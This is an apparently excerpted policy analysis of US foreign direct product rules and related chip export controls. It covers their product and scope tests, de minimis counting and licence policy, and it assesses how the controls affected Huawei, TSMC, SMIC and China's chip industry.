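A foreign-made item comes under American jurisdiction only if it meets both a product test and a scope test. The product test concerns how the item was made. The official text, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, gives two main ways to meet it. The item may be the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as a chip design made with American design software. Or it may come from a plant that is itself a direct product of listed American technology or has a "major component" that is.

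A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A chip factory that buys nearly all its machines from Japan and Europe could still meet the product test if it can't make chips without one American inspection tool.

The scope test depends on where the item is going, who will receive it or what they will use it for. Most versions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of this. As under the Iran statutes, ignoring obvious warning signs doesn't protect the seller, because knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

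An item that meets both tests is "subject to" the regulations, but the seller doesn't always need a licence. Other provisions determine whether one is necessary and how readily BIS will grant it. BIS can therefore keep jurisdiction over a product while relaxing or tightening the conditions for selling it.

### How the tests changed

The oldest version, aimed at protecting national security, applies only when the American technology is sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient and the foreign product is itself under national-security controls. It would usually not cover an ordinary smartphone chip, even if the chip's designers and manufacturer both depended on American tools.

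BIS rewrote the rule for Huawei in May 2020 through footnote 1 to the Entity List. The new version covered chip designs that Huawei produced with listed American software, and chips that foreign factories made to those designs on American equipment. Some of the listed American inputs could go to most countries without a licence. BIS gave foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, about 120 days to finish and ship chips already in production.

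Under the May version, Huawei could no longer have its own chips made, but it could still buy similar ones that another company had designed. BIS closed this gap in August 2020 by dropping the requirement that Huawei be the designer. The rule now applied if Huawei was a party to the deal, or if the item would go into something Huawei produced, bought or ordered. If Huawei ordered a memory chip that a Korean company had designed for general sale, the rule therefore covered it.

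| Version | Foreign-made items covered | Destination, user or use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Footnote 1, May 2020 | Huawei's chip designs and chips made to them | Huawei and listed affiliates |
| Footnote 1, August 2020 | Any product of listed American technology, or of a plant that depends on it | Deals involving Huawei, or goods for its products |
| Footnote 4, October 2022 | Much the same | Listed Chinese firms, initially 28 |
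| Advanced computing, October 2022 | Advanced chips and computers containing them | China at first, worldwide from 2025 |
| Supercomputer, October 2022 | Any product of listed American technology, or of a plant that depends on it | Supercomputers in China |
| Chip equipment, December 2024 | Specified advanced tools | China and other countries under US arms embargoes |
| Footnote 5, December 2024 | A wider range of chipmaking tools | Listed firms linked to advanced Chinese chipmaking |

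The footnote 4 rule of October 2022 applied the Huawei model to other companies, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* points out. A year later, BIS added 13 more Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips. Foundries would need a BIS licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

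A listed company can get around such rules by asking an unlisted one to place the order, so the advanced-computing rule covers a type of chip regardless of who orders it. The supercomputer rule is based on use, so even an ordinary component can need a licence if the seller knows it is for a supercomputer in China. Without the narrow scope test, that rule would cover a large share of the world's electronics.

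BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (December 2024) added a third way to meet the product test. A chipmaking machine can now meet it by containing a chip from a plant that depends on listed American technology, even if that plant is outside the United States. Production also includes packaging and testing, so a chip made in a European factory on European machines may still count if it is tested on American equipment. Almost every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, and very few chips are made, packaged and tested without any American tools.

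BIS has also made the footnote 5 rule depend less on naming companies. As of August 2026, the rule also covered any company, listed or not, at a site in China that makes advanced logic or memory chips, so splitting a fab off into a new company would not take it outside the rule. A broader rule aimed at the same problem extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS (2025) suspended it for a year that November.

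### A Taiwanese foundry with an order from Huawei

Suppose Huawei designs a phone processor and asks a Taiwanese foundry to make it. The foundry can't make the chip without its American machines for depositing and etching material, which is enough to meet the product test. The design probably meets it separately if Huawei's engineers used American software. Huawei has a footnote 1 entry and is the buyer, which meets the scope test. The foundry therefore needs a licence from BIS.

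The foundry could not avoid the footnote 1 rule by having the chip finished elsewhere, because the rule also covers unfinished wafers. If the foundry sold the wafers to an electronics firm in Singapore that had no connection with Huawei, the rule would not apply. If the Singapore firm was buying for Huawei, whether the rule applied would depend on what the foundry knew or had reason to know.

The knowledge requirement is the weakest part of the scope test. A foundry gains from a large order and may never see the device its chips go into, so it has little reason to question the customer closely. If the customer lies convincingly, the foundry may not have knowledge in the legal sense. An AI chip would be easier to control than a phone processor, because the advanced-computing rule applies to it even if no listed company is involved.

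### A Dutch DUV machine for a listed fab

Suppose a Dutch manufacturer wants to sell a DUV lithography machine to a Chinese fab with a footnote 5 entry. The machine can meet the product test because it contains control chips from factories that use American equipment. Under the chip-equipment rule, the most precise DUV machines meet the scope test if they are going to China. For a somewhat less precise machine, the scope test depends on whether the buyer has a footnote 5 entry or makes advanced chips.

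Even so, the manufacturer doesn't need an American licence if it ships from the Netherlands. BIS exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the licence requirements of the December 2024 rules. The Dutch government decides whether to license the sale under its own controls. BIS did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan, so a similar tool shipped from either would need its permission.

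Exemptions differ between versions of the rule. According to TIMEWELL, shipments from Japan are exempt from the chip-equipment and footnote 5 rules, but not from the footnote 1, footnote 4 or advanced-computing rules. A Japanese company may therefore need an American licence to sell Huawei an ordinary chip but not to sell a Chinese fab an advanced machine. It would probably need a Japanese licence for the machine. The difference makes sense if BIS expects Japan to restrict exports of the machine but not sales to Huawei.

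BIS used a neater method for one class of DUV machines. A separate rule gives BIS jurisdiction over them if they contain any controlled American content and the buyer will use them to make certain advanced chips. The rule stops applying when the country of export puts the machine on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. The exporting government can regain control over its manufacturer's sales this way without waiting for BIS to add the country to a list.

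However, the exemption doesn't require that government to refuse any licences, and two countries that control the same machine can disagree sharply about whether to allow a sale. The MATCH Act, a proposal in Congress, would press allies to align their controls with those of the United States.

### Counting American content

The de minimis rule is a separate route to American jurisdiction. It asks how much controlled American content is in the product:

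share = value of controlled American content ÷ total value of the product × 100

For China the rule applies when the share is above 25%. For the most heavily restricted destinations, such as Iran, the limit is 10%.

If a $50 million foreign-made machine contains $9 million of controlled American parts, those parts make up 18% of its value, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not give BIS jurisdiction over a sale to China. The manufacturer could include up to $12.5 million of controlled parts, or 25%, and stay within the limit. The limit for Iran is lower, and the same machine would be well over it.

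Whether a part counts as "controlled" depends on the destination. BIS tells firms to leave out parts that could go there without a licence. Suppose the machine contained $14 million of American parts, of which $5 million could go to China without a licence. The correct share for China would be 18%, whereas counting all the parts would give 28% and bring the sale under American rules. For Iran, where nearly all American parts need a licence, the manufacturer might have to count the full $14 million.

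The American share also depends on the machine's price. If its market value fell from $50 million to $35 million while the American parts still cost $9 million, the share would rise to 25.7%. Firms must therefore keep records of how they reached their figures and whether they used actual market prices. They also can't count American software that they send separately in the share. A later software update falls under the regulations even if the machine does not.

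BIS has set the threshold at zero for some products. Certain advanced chipmaking tools going to China come under the regulations if they contain even one American-origin chip listed in the electronics, computing or telecommunications sections of the control list. The threshold is also zero for a broader range of tools when the buyer has a footnote 5 entry or will use the tools to make advanced logic or memory chips.

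If the $50 million machine is one of these tools and contains such a chip, the 18% calculation no longer matters. A $5 chip would have the same legal effect as the $9 million of parts. A sale from an exempt country might still not need an American licence, but the manufacturer would have to show that the exemption applied.

A percentage threshold gives manufacturers a reason to replace American parts until their products fall below it. With a zero threshold, they have to remove every listed American chip, which is harder but possible. Under the FDPR, even that isn't enough, because a Korean toolmaker could replace an American control chip with a Taiwanese one and the machine could still meet the product test if the Taiwanese factory uses American equipment. To avoid the rule, the toolmaker would need chips from factories that don't depend on listed American technology, and a drafter who wants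 lasting control should worry about how soon such factories will exist.

### Changing licence policy without changing jurisdiction

When a sale needs a licence, BIS can either judge each application on its merits or apply a presumption of denial, under which it normally refuses. In 2020, it generally refused licences for Huawei but was willing to consider products that supported only 4G or older networks. The chip rule could therefore keep Huawei out of 5G while allowing some of its older business to continue.

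BIS made a larger change in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The chips stayed under American jurisdiction, but BIS could now approve sales on conditions. One condition capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what its maker had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Another required the Chinese recipient to screen its customers for unauthorised remote use.

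One drawback of this flexibility is that a foreign government that restricts its own companies' sales may find that Washington has approved sales by an American competitor. Licence conditions can also be difficult to police after delivery, particularly if the customer is in China and the Chinese government doesn't want American inspectors there.

### Presumptions for foundries

A foundry that doesn't know who will use a chip can escape the scope test. BIS addressed this in January 2025 by requiring foundries and chip packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). According to BIS (2026), they can overcome the presumption by relying on approved designers, approved packagers or "authorized" designers who meet set criteria.

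If a little-known designer in Singapore orders an advanced chip and says it is for cars, the foundry must still treat the chip as a restricted AI processor until it has the evidence the rule requires. This gives the foundry less to gain from not asking questions, and it lets inspectors check the foundry's paperwork instead of trying to prove what its managers knew. The burden falls on honest small designers, who may lose their place in the production queue while they prove that they qualify.

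BIS can also notify an individual company that a particular foreign-made item falls under an FDPR and needs a licence. Officials can give the notice orally if they follow it with a written one within two working days. This is much faster than amending a regulation, but other companies selling the same item may not know about the notice.

### The presumption against Huawei's own chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS used the FDPR to discourage people from buying Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers the rule against buying, selling, financing, storing, using or otherwise dealing with an item subject to the regulations when a person knows that a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. BIS presumed that the rule applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D AI processors. It listed these only as examples, and the same reasoning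 covered other advanced AI chips from Chinese-headquartered companies.

BIS reasoned that Chinese AI chips probably depend on American design software or on chipmaking equipment derived from American technology. Sending the design files to the factory would then need a licence, and so would sending the finished chips back to the designer. Huawei's involvement could create a separate licence requirement. If nobody had obtained the licences, someone had probably broken the rules before any customer received the chips.

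A data-centre operator in Malaysia could therefore risk American penalties for running a Huawei server, even if it bought the server openly and paid in its own currency. BIS said that a buyer should first ask its supplier to confirm that both the production technology and the finished chip had the necessary authorisations, which a seller without a licence can't truthfully do. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities, so researchers can take an Ascend apart but can't train a model on it.

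The effect on a third party is close to that of a secondary sanction, but the legal form differs. BIS is accusing the buyer of dealing in goods from an earlier violation, so it needs a link to American technology somewhere in the chip's production. That link may weaken as Chinese firms adopt domestic software and machines. The presumption could be wrong for a future Ascend chip designed without American software and made without equipment derived from American technology.

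The guidance rests on what BIS calls a "high probability" and does not establish that any particular chip was illegal. A company facing penalties could therefore dispute the facts, though few would want to be the test case. The position is different inside China, where the authorities want firms to buy domestic chips. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reports that Beijing denounced the guidance and invoked its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

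### Chinese-headquartered firms abroad

A rule based only on destination can miss a Chinese company's data centre in another country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed this. From that November, it required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself was elsewhere.

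In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing such chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan, which gave exporters reason to ask whether the older requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, might have appeared free to buy chips that it could not have bought in 2024.

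On 31 May 2026 BIS answered that the requirement still applied. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the decision not to enforce the worldwide plan never covered sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, noted that BIS issued the guidance on a Sunday, which it rarely does. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

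BIS did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* warned that BIS could pursue future violations on a strict-liability basis, meaning exporters could face penalties even if they did not intend to break the rule.

BIS could have avoided much of this confusion when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. A drafter who moves an existing restriction into a larger scheme should state whether the restriction survives if the scheme fails. Otherwise companies may spend months acting on different readings, and those that read the rule most permissively will sell the most chips.

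### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A ban on selling chips to Chinese-headquartered firms still leaves them free to rent computing power from others. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to these firms.

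The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. That is far fewer than leading developers use to train their largest models. Linked data centres count together, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the limit. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content to customers, if the operator files a report.

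The rule still depends on the FDPR because BIS needs a basis for jurisdiction over chips that never enter the United States, such as one made by a Taiwanese foundry and sent straight to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the advanced-computing rule while formally rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rescission also removed an FDPR for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

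Here too, BIS has tried to discourage exporters from staying ignorant of how their chips are used. If a data centre can't or won't explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows that the forbidden use will occur, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exporter also can't build the chips into a foreign-made server to qualify for the de minimis rule. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

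BIS's authority for all this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously said its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it once thought it might need legislation.

One possible answer is that the regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. A data centre might therefore make a regulated transfer by renting existing chips to a new customer, even though nobody moves them. This reading is plausible for a customer who takes over a whole building, but harder to apply to one who rents a few hundred chips by the hour and leaves the next day.

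BIS now also says that its older headquarters rule always covered chips bought indirectly for a Chinese company, and data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants firms that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Companies could reasonably complain if BIS punished them for conduct that relied on its earlier advice about cloud services.

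The same rule narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption about advanced chips. Companies headquartered outside Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries can no longer qualify as authorized designers. Israeli designers are among those excluded, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. The restriction makes it harder for a Chinese company to use a front in a loosely supervised country, but it also penalises designers for where they are based, regardless of who their customers are.

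BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further chip controls and worse treatment under American export rules. Like secondary tariffs, these threats put pressure on governments as well as firms. They are more credible against a country that only hosts data centres than against Malaysia or Singapore, whose factories package and test chips that American companies need.

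## Judging the results on Huawei and Chinese chipmakers

BIS published its first chip rule for Huawei in May 2020. By mid-September, Huawei had lost Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, which made its best processors. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei directly since then, according to a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix also say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

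Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, accounting for about 14% of its revenue, but losing that business cost TSMC less than the share implies. Chips were so scarce in 2020 and 2021 that other customers took over the production lines, and TSMC's revenue kept growing. G in the compliance inequality was therefore small, while L was enormous because TSMC can't run its factories without American equipment.

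### The companies that carried on

Seagate, an American maker of hard-disk drives, kept supplying Huawei after its competitors stopped, so the backfiller in this case came from the country that wrote the rule. BIS alleged that Seagate committed 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023). WTTL's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations* reports that Seagate supplied more than 7.4 million drives and signed a three-year agreement giving it priority over Huawei's other suppliers.

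BIS (2023) fined Seagate $300 million, its largest standalone administrative penalty until then. The drives had sold for about $1.1 billion, and BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on them, which would put the profit below $150 million. A seller that expected to earn nearly $150 million and risked only the fine would stop only if it thought the chance of punishment was close to 50%. Seagate risked more than the fine, but it said it had believed the sales were legal. A seller that thinks a rule doesn't cover its product will see almost no chance of punishment, however large the fine.

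Later penalties were larger relative to the sales. Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, paid $252.5 million in February 2026 for sending about $126 million of equipment through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* explains that BIS treated the machines as American goods, so that case didn't depend on the FDPR. BIS imposed the penalty more than three years after the last shipment.

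### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei anyway

The most damaging failure involved TSMC. In 2024 researchers at TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC-made silicon inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had reportedly ordered the dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) and passed them on to Huawei. Sophgo denies this, according to Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American authorities.

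The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reported that CSIS put the figure at more than 2 million, based on unnamed government officials. Neither TSMC nor Huawei has published a number.

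Even the lower estimate is large compared with Huawei's shipments. SemiAnalysis put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, about 1.3 million in total. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the newer 910C uses two. If every chip shipped had used two, Huawei would have needed 2.6 million dies. TSMC's dies could have met all of that need by SemiAnalysis's estimate and about three-quarters of it by CSIS's estimate.

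SMIC was also making Ascend dies in those years, so Huawei may have kept some of the stockpile for later. TechInsights still found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C in October 2025, along with older Samsung and SK Hynix memory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei's 2024 and 2025 shipments therefore don't prove what Chinese factories can make, because they relied mostly on Taiwanese production.

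In April 2025 the Commerce Department was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more against TSMC, according to Tweakers' Dutch summary of a Reuters report. No penalty had become public by early December 2026. TSMC makes nearly all of America's most advanced AI chips, so Washington has the same reason to hesitate to penalize it as it does with a giant bank.

TSMC has become more cautious since then. After BIS tightened its rules for foundries in November 2026, TSMC reportedly paused shipments of some phone, television and car chips to Chinese designers until the designers could prove the chips were permitted (Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). A short pause would be mostly a paperwork delay, but a long one would be overcompliance and would send business to Chinese foundries.

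### Huawei's fall and return

Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and 190 million in 2020, but only about 35 million in 2021. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. The FDPR didn't cause all of this. Huawei had lost access to Google's apps when the US put it on the Entity List in 2019, which hurt its sales outside China. It also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, so the 2021 count excludes Honor's phones. But Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough parts for it, so the rule was partly responsible for that loss.

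Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, about 3% below its 2020 peak before adjusting for inflation. By then the company was selling phones with Chinese-made processors. The Mate 60 Pro, launched in August 2023, had a main chip that SMIC made on a "7 nm-class" process. The number labels a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

SMIC did this with DUV lithography machines, because the Dutch government has kept the newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print the finest patterns in a single exposure, so SMIC splits a pattern into two, three or four exposures and aligns them on top of each other. Each extra exposure adds a risk of misalignment or a defect. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many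 scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its EUV machines.

SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* put China's gap in advanced logic chips at about five years, since TSMC had introduced its 7 nm process in 2018. That gap is weaker evidence that the controls worked than it seems, because SMIC was nearly as far behind before BIS wrote the Huawei rule. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent.

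Huawei itself lost far more ground. In October 2020 its best phone used a 5 nm TSMC chip, the newest generation on sale. Three years later its best phone used a chip generation from 2018. The FDPR caused that drop by forcing Huawei to switch from TSMC to SMIC, and the EUV ban kept SMIC from buying the machines it needed to follow TSMC to newer generations.

SMIC hasn't closed the gap since. TSMC began producing 2 nm chips in volume in late 2025, while SMIC makes Huawei's latest AI chip on a process that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* still describes as 7 nm-class. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SMIC has still done well commercially. Its revenue doubled from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $8 billion in 2024, much of it from older kinds of chip.

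### Ascend output and performance

Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It aims to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips. Because the TSMC stockpile is running down, 2026 is the first year in which Ascend output will be a fair test of what China's own factories can produce, but the production figures so far are only targets.

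According to the makers' specifications, a 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion eight-bit calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs nearly 2,000 trillion, and its B200, sold since late 2024, about 4,500 trillion. At those speeds, 750,000 Ascends would match roughly 170,000 B200s. Performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so the true ratio could be better or worse for Huawei.

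Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its 2025 "super-node" combined 384 Ascend 910C chips and outperformed an Nvidia rack of 72 processors, but used about four times as much electricity. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reported Huawei's claim that customers had installed more than 1,000 of these systems. That would take at least 384,000 chips, which is plausible given the shipment estimates. Huawei also says its Ascend 960 is three quarters ahead of schedule.

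Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that Huawei gave no sales figures. The claim is easy to believe, since Nvidia's chief executive has put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero, but higher sales are weak evidence of quality when the main competitor is absent. Xu conceded that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best and that Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also acknowledged the supply shortfall at its annual conference.

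### What a 40% yield means

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Hindustan Times, citing "industry insiders", reported in December 2026 that making advanced chips with older lithography tools gives a yield of only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. The Financial Times, also citing unnamed sources, had reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. If the later figure repeats the earlier one, it is nearly two years out of date. SMIC and Huawei publish no yields that could be used to check this.

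A yield also means little without the size of the chip. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of good chips is roughly

Y = e^(−A×D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For an AI die of 6 square centimetres, a 40% yield implies about 0.15 defects per square centimetre, and an 80% yield about 0.04. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre from the first of those production lines would have a yield of 86%. The same factory can therefore have a poor yield on AI chips and a respectable one on phone chips, and reports often fail to specify which they mean. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, which is a different process as well.

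Halving the yield doubles the number of wafers needed for each working chip and so roughly doubles the cost, which a government can choose to pay. The yield would also have to be much lower than 40% to explain Huawei's shortage. At 40%, about 36 of the 90 or so dies of 6 square centimetres on a standard wafer would work. Huawei's reported ceiling of 1.6 million dies in 2026 would then take about 44,000 wafers, or 3,700 a month. Tom's Hardware puts capacity for 22 nm and finer chips at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more this year. Much of that capacity can't make 7 nm chips, and phone processors compete for the rest, but Huawei's dies would need less than a tenth of the total.

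Memory is a more likely bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. China has depended on Korean suppliers for it. SemiAnalysis identified HBM as Huawei's main constraint in 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it calculated that China could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, using yields that SemiAnalysis considered conservative. BIS brought HBM under an FDPR in December 2024. If SemiAnalysis is right, that rule may now be restricting Ascend output more than any limit on lithography.

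Fedasiuk and Torres put China's output at 1–2% of the capacity of the "US-led chip ecosystem". They favour tighter controls and expect China to catch up quickly without such controls, so they had no reason to understate its output. But the comparison is imprecise because it doesn't separate AI chips from other advanced chips.

### Counting China's DUV machines

Hindustan Times also reported that China's stock of DUV machines had more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340, citing "one estimate". The source is almost certainly a September 2026 report by Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. They counted 343 machines, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. By their estimates, China bought 179 of these in 2024 and 2025, so it had at most 164 at the end of 2023, which is consistent with the stock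 having more than doubled.

CTS counted 343 machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported between 2012 and early 2026. It did not subtract any that the fabs had since scrapped or re-exported, so "at least 340" may overstate how many they still have. The count covers only immersion machines, the more precise kind of DUV tool, which print through a thin layer of water, so a count of all DUV machines would be higher. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that 350 advanced machines are in operation, but that figure may not be independent of the CTS count.

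Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* found the total plausible but could not reconstruct the 2024 and 2025 purchases from the accounts of ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of these machines. The CTS figure of about 90 for 2024 is 70% of the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide that year. SpaceWar reported that a House committee's investigation found the same share, up from 26% in 2022, so CTS and the committee may be relying on the same data.

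Chinese fabs had a strong reason to buy early. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the most advanced immersion machines in September 2023, but did not require them for the next model down, which makes up about 270 of the 343 machines, until a year later. It still approves some sales of that model case by case. ASML attributes part of the 2024 surge to orders delayed by earlier supply problems, so not all of it was stockpiling. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

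CTS estimates that one of these 270 machines could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalent chips a year in a well-equipped fab. At that rate, all of them could support more than 27 million, many times what Huawei makes. But most are used to make memory chips and ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and their owners may lack the other tools that advanced production needs. To shift this capacity towards AI chips, China would have to make fewer of those other chips and have enough memory and other equipment.

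### Beijing's aims and spending

The export rules have not made Beijing less ambitious about chips. Self-sufficiency in semiconductors was already a top industrial priority, and after 2018 it became a top national-security priority too. CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* traces this change to the American controls on ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, in 2018 and on Huawei in 2019. Both controls came before the FDPR for Huawei, so the rule confirmed a fear Beijing already had.

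China's spending followed a similar course. The state set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and its second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The third, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* says that this fund has given priority to chipmaking equipment, where the American and Dutch controls are tightest. But it also stresses that the drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, so Beijing might have raised the third fund without them.

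### Did the controls delay China or build its industry?

Supporters of the controls argue that they delayed China by years, and that most of its progress since then came through gaps such as Sophgo's orders and the unrestricted DUV machines. Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Before 2019, a fab manager who could buy a proven American machine had little reason to risk a production line on a local one. Once Washington could cut off the American supplier, buying local machines protected fabs against that risk, and gave Chinese toolmakers revenue and experience with their machines in real factories.

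| Evidence | If the controls mainly delayed China | If they mainly built a rival industry | Record so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology with few gaps in the controls | China stays far behind | Local versions arrive sooner than planned | No Chinese EUV machine in commercial use |
| Tools that restricted fabs can't buy abroad | Local tools sell slowly because they perform badly | Local sales grow fastest here | Fast growth in etching and deposition |
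| Ascend output without TSMC dies | Stalls | Keeps rising | Targets rising; results not yet known |
| Foreign tools become available again | Fabs return to them | Fabs keep buying local ones | Not tested |

The critics' best evidence is the growing share of the Chinese market held by local toolmakers. Hindustan Times reported that it rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and both figures come from Bernstein. CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* reported that Bernstein put the share at 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* instead puts it at over 30%. Estimates differ depending on which machines they count and whether they include foreign-owned fabs.

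Local toolmakers' share of the market can rise even if their sales don't. Suppose they sell $8 billion of equipment and foreign firms sell $42 billion, so the local share is 16%. If foreign sales then drop to $30 billion because the fabs have finished stockpiling, the local share rises to 21%. China bought foreign lithography tools heavily in 2024 and less in 2025, so some of the increase Bernstein found may have come about this way. But Bernstein also found real growth in domestic supply, of 67% in deposition equipment, which lays thin films on a wafer, and 37% in dry etching equipment, which removes material.

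American companies are strong in both fields, and Washington had barred them from supplying China's advanced fabs, so the growth is where the critics would expect it. But Chinese firms were already relatively good at etching before the controls and might have grown quickly there anyway. Local progress has been much slower in lithography, where ASML could still sell to most Chinese fabs. That also fits the critics' argument, because fabs had less need for a local machine, but progress may also be slower simply because lithography is harder.

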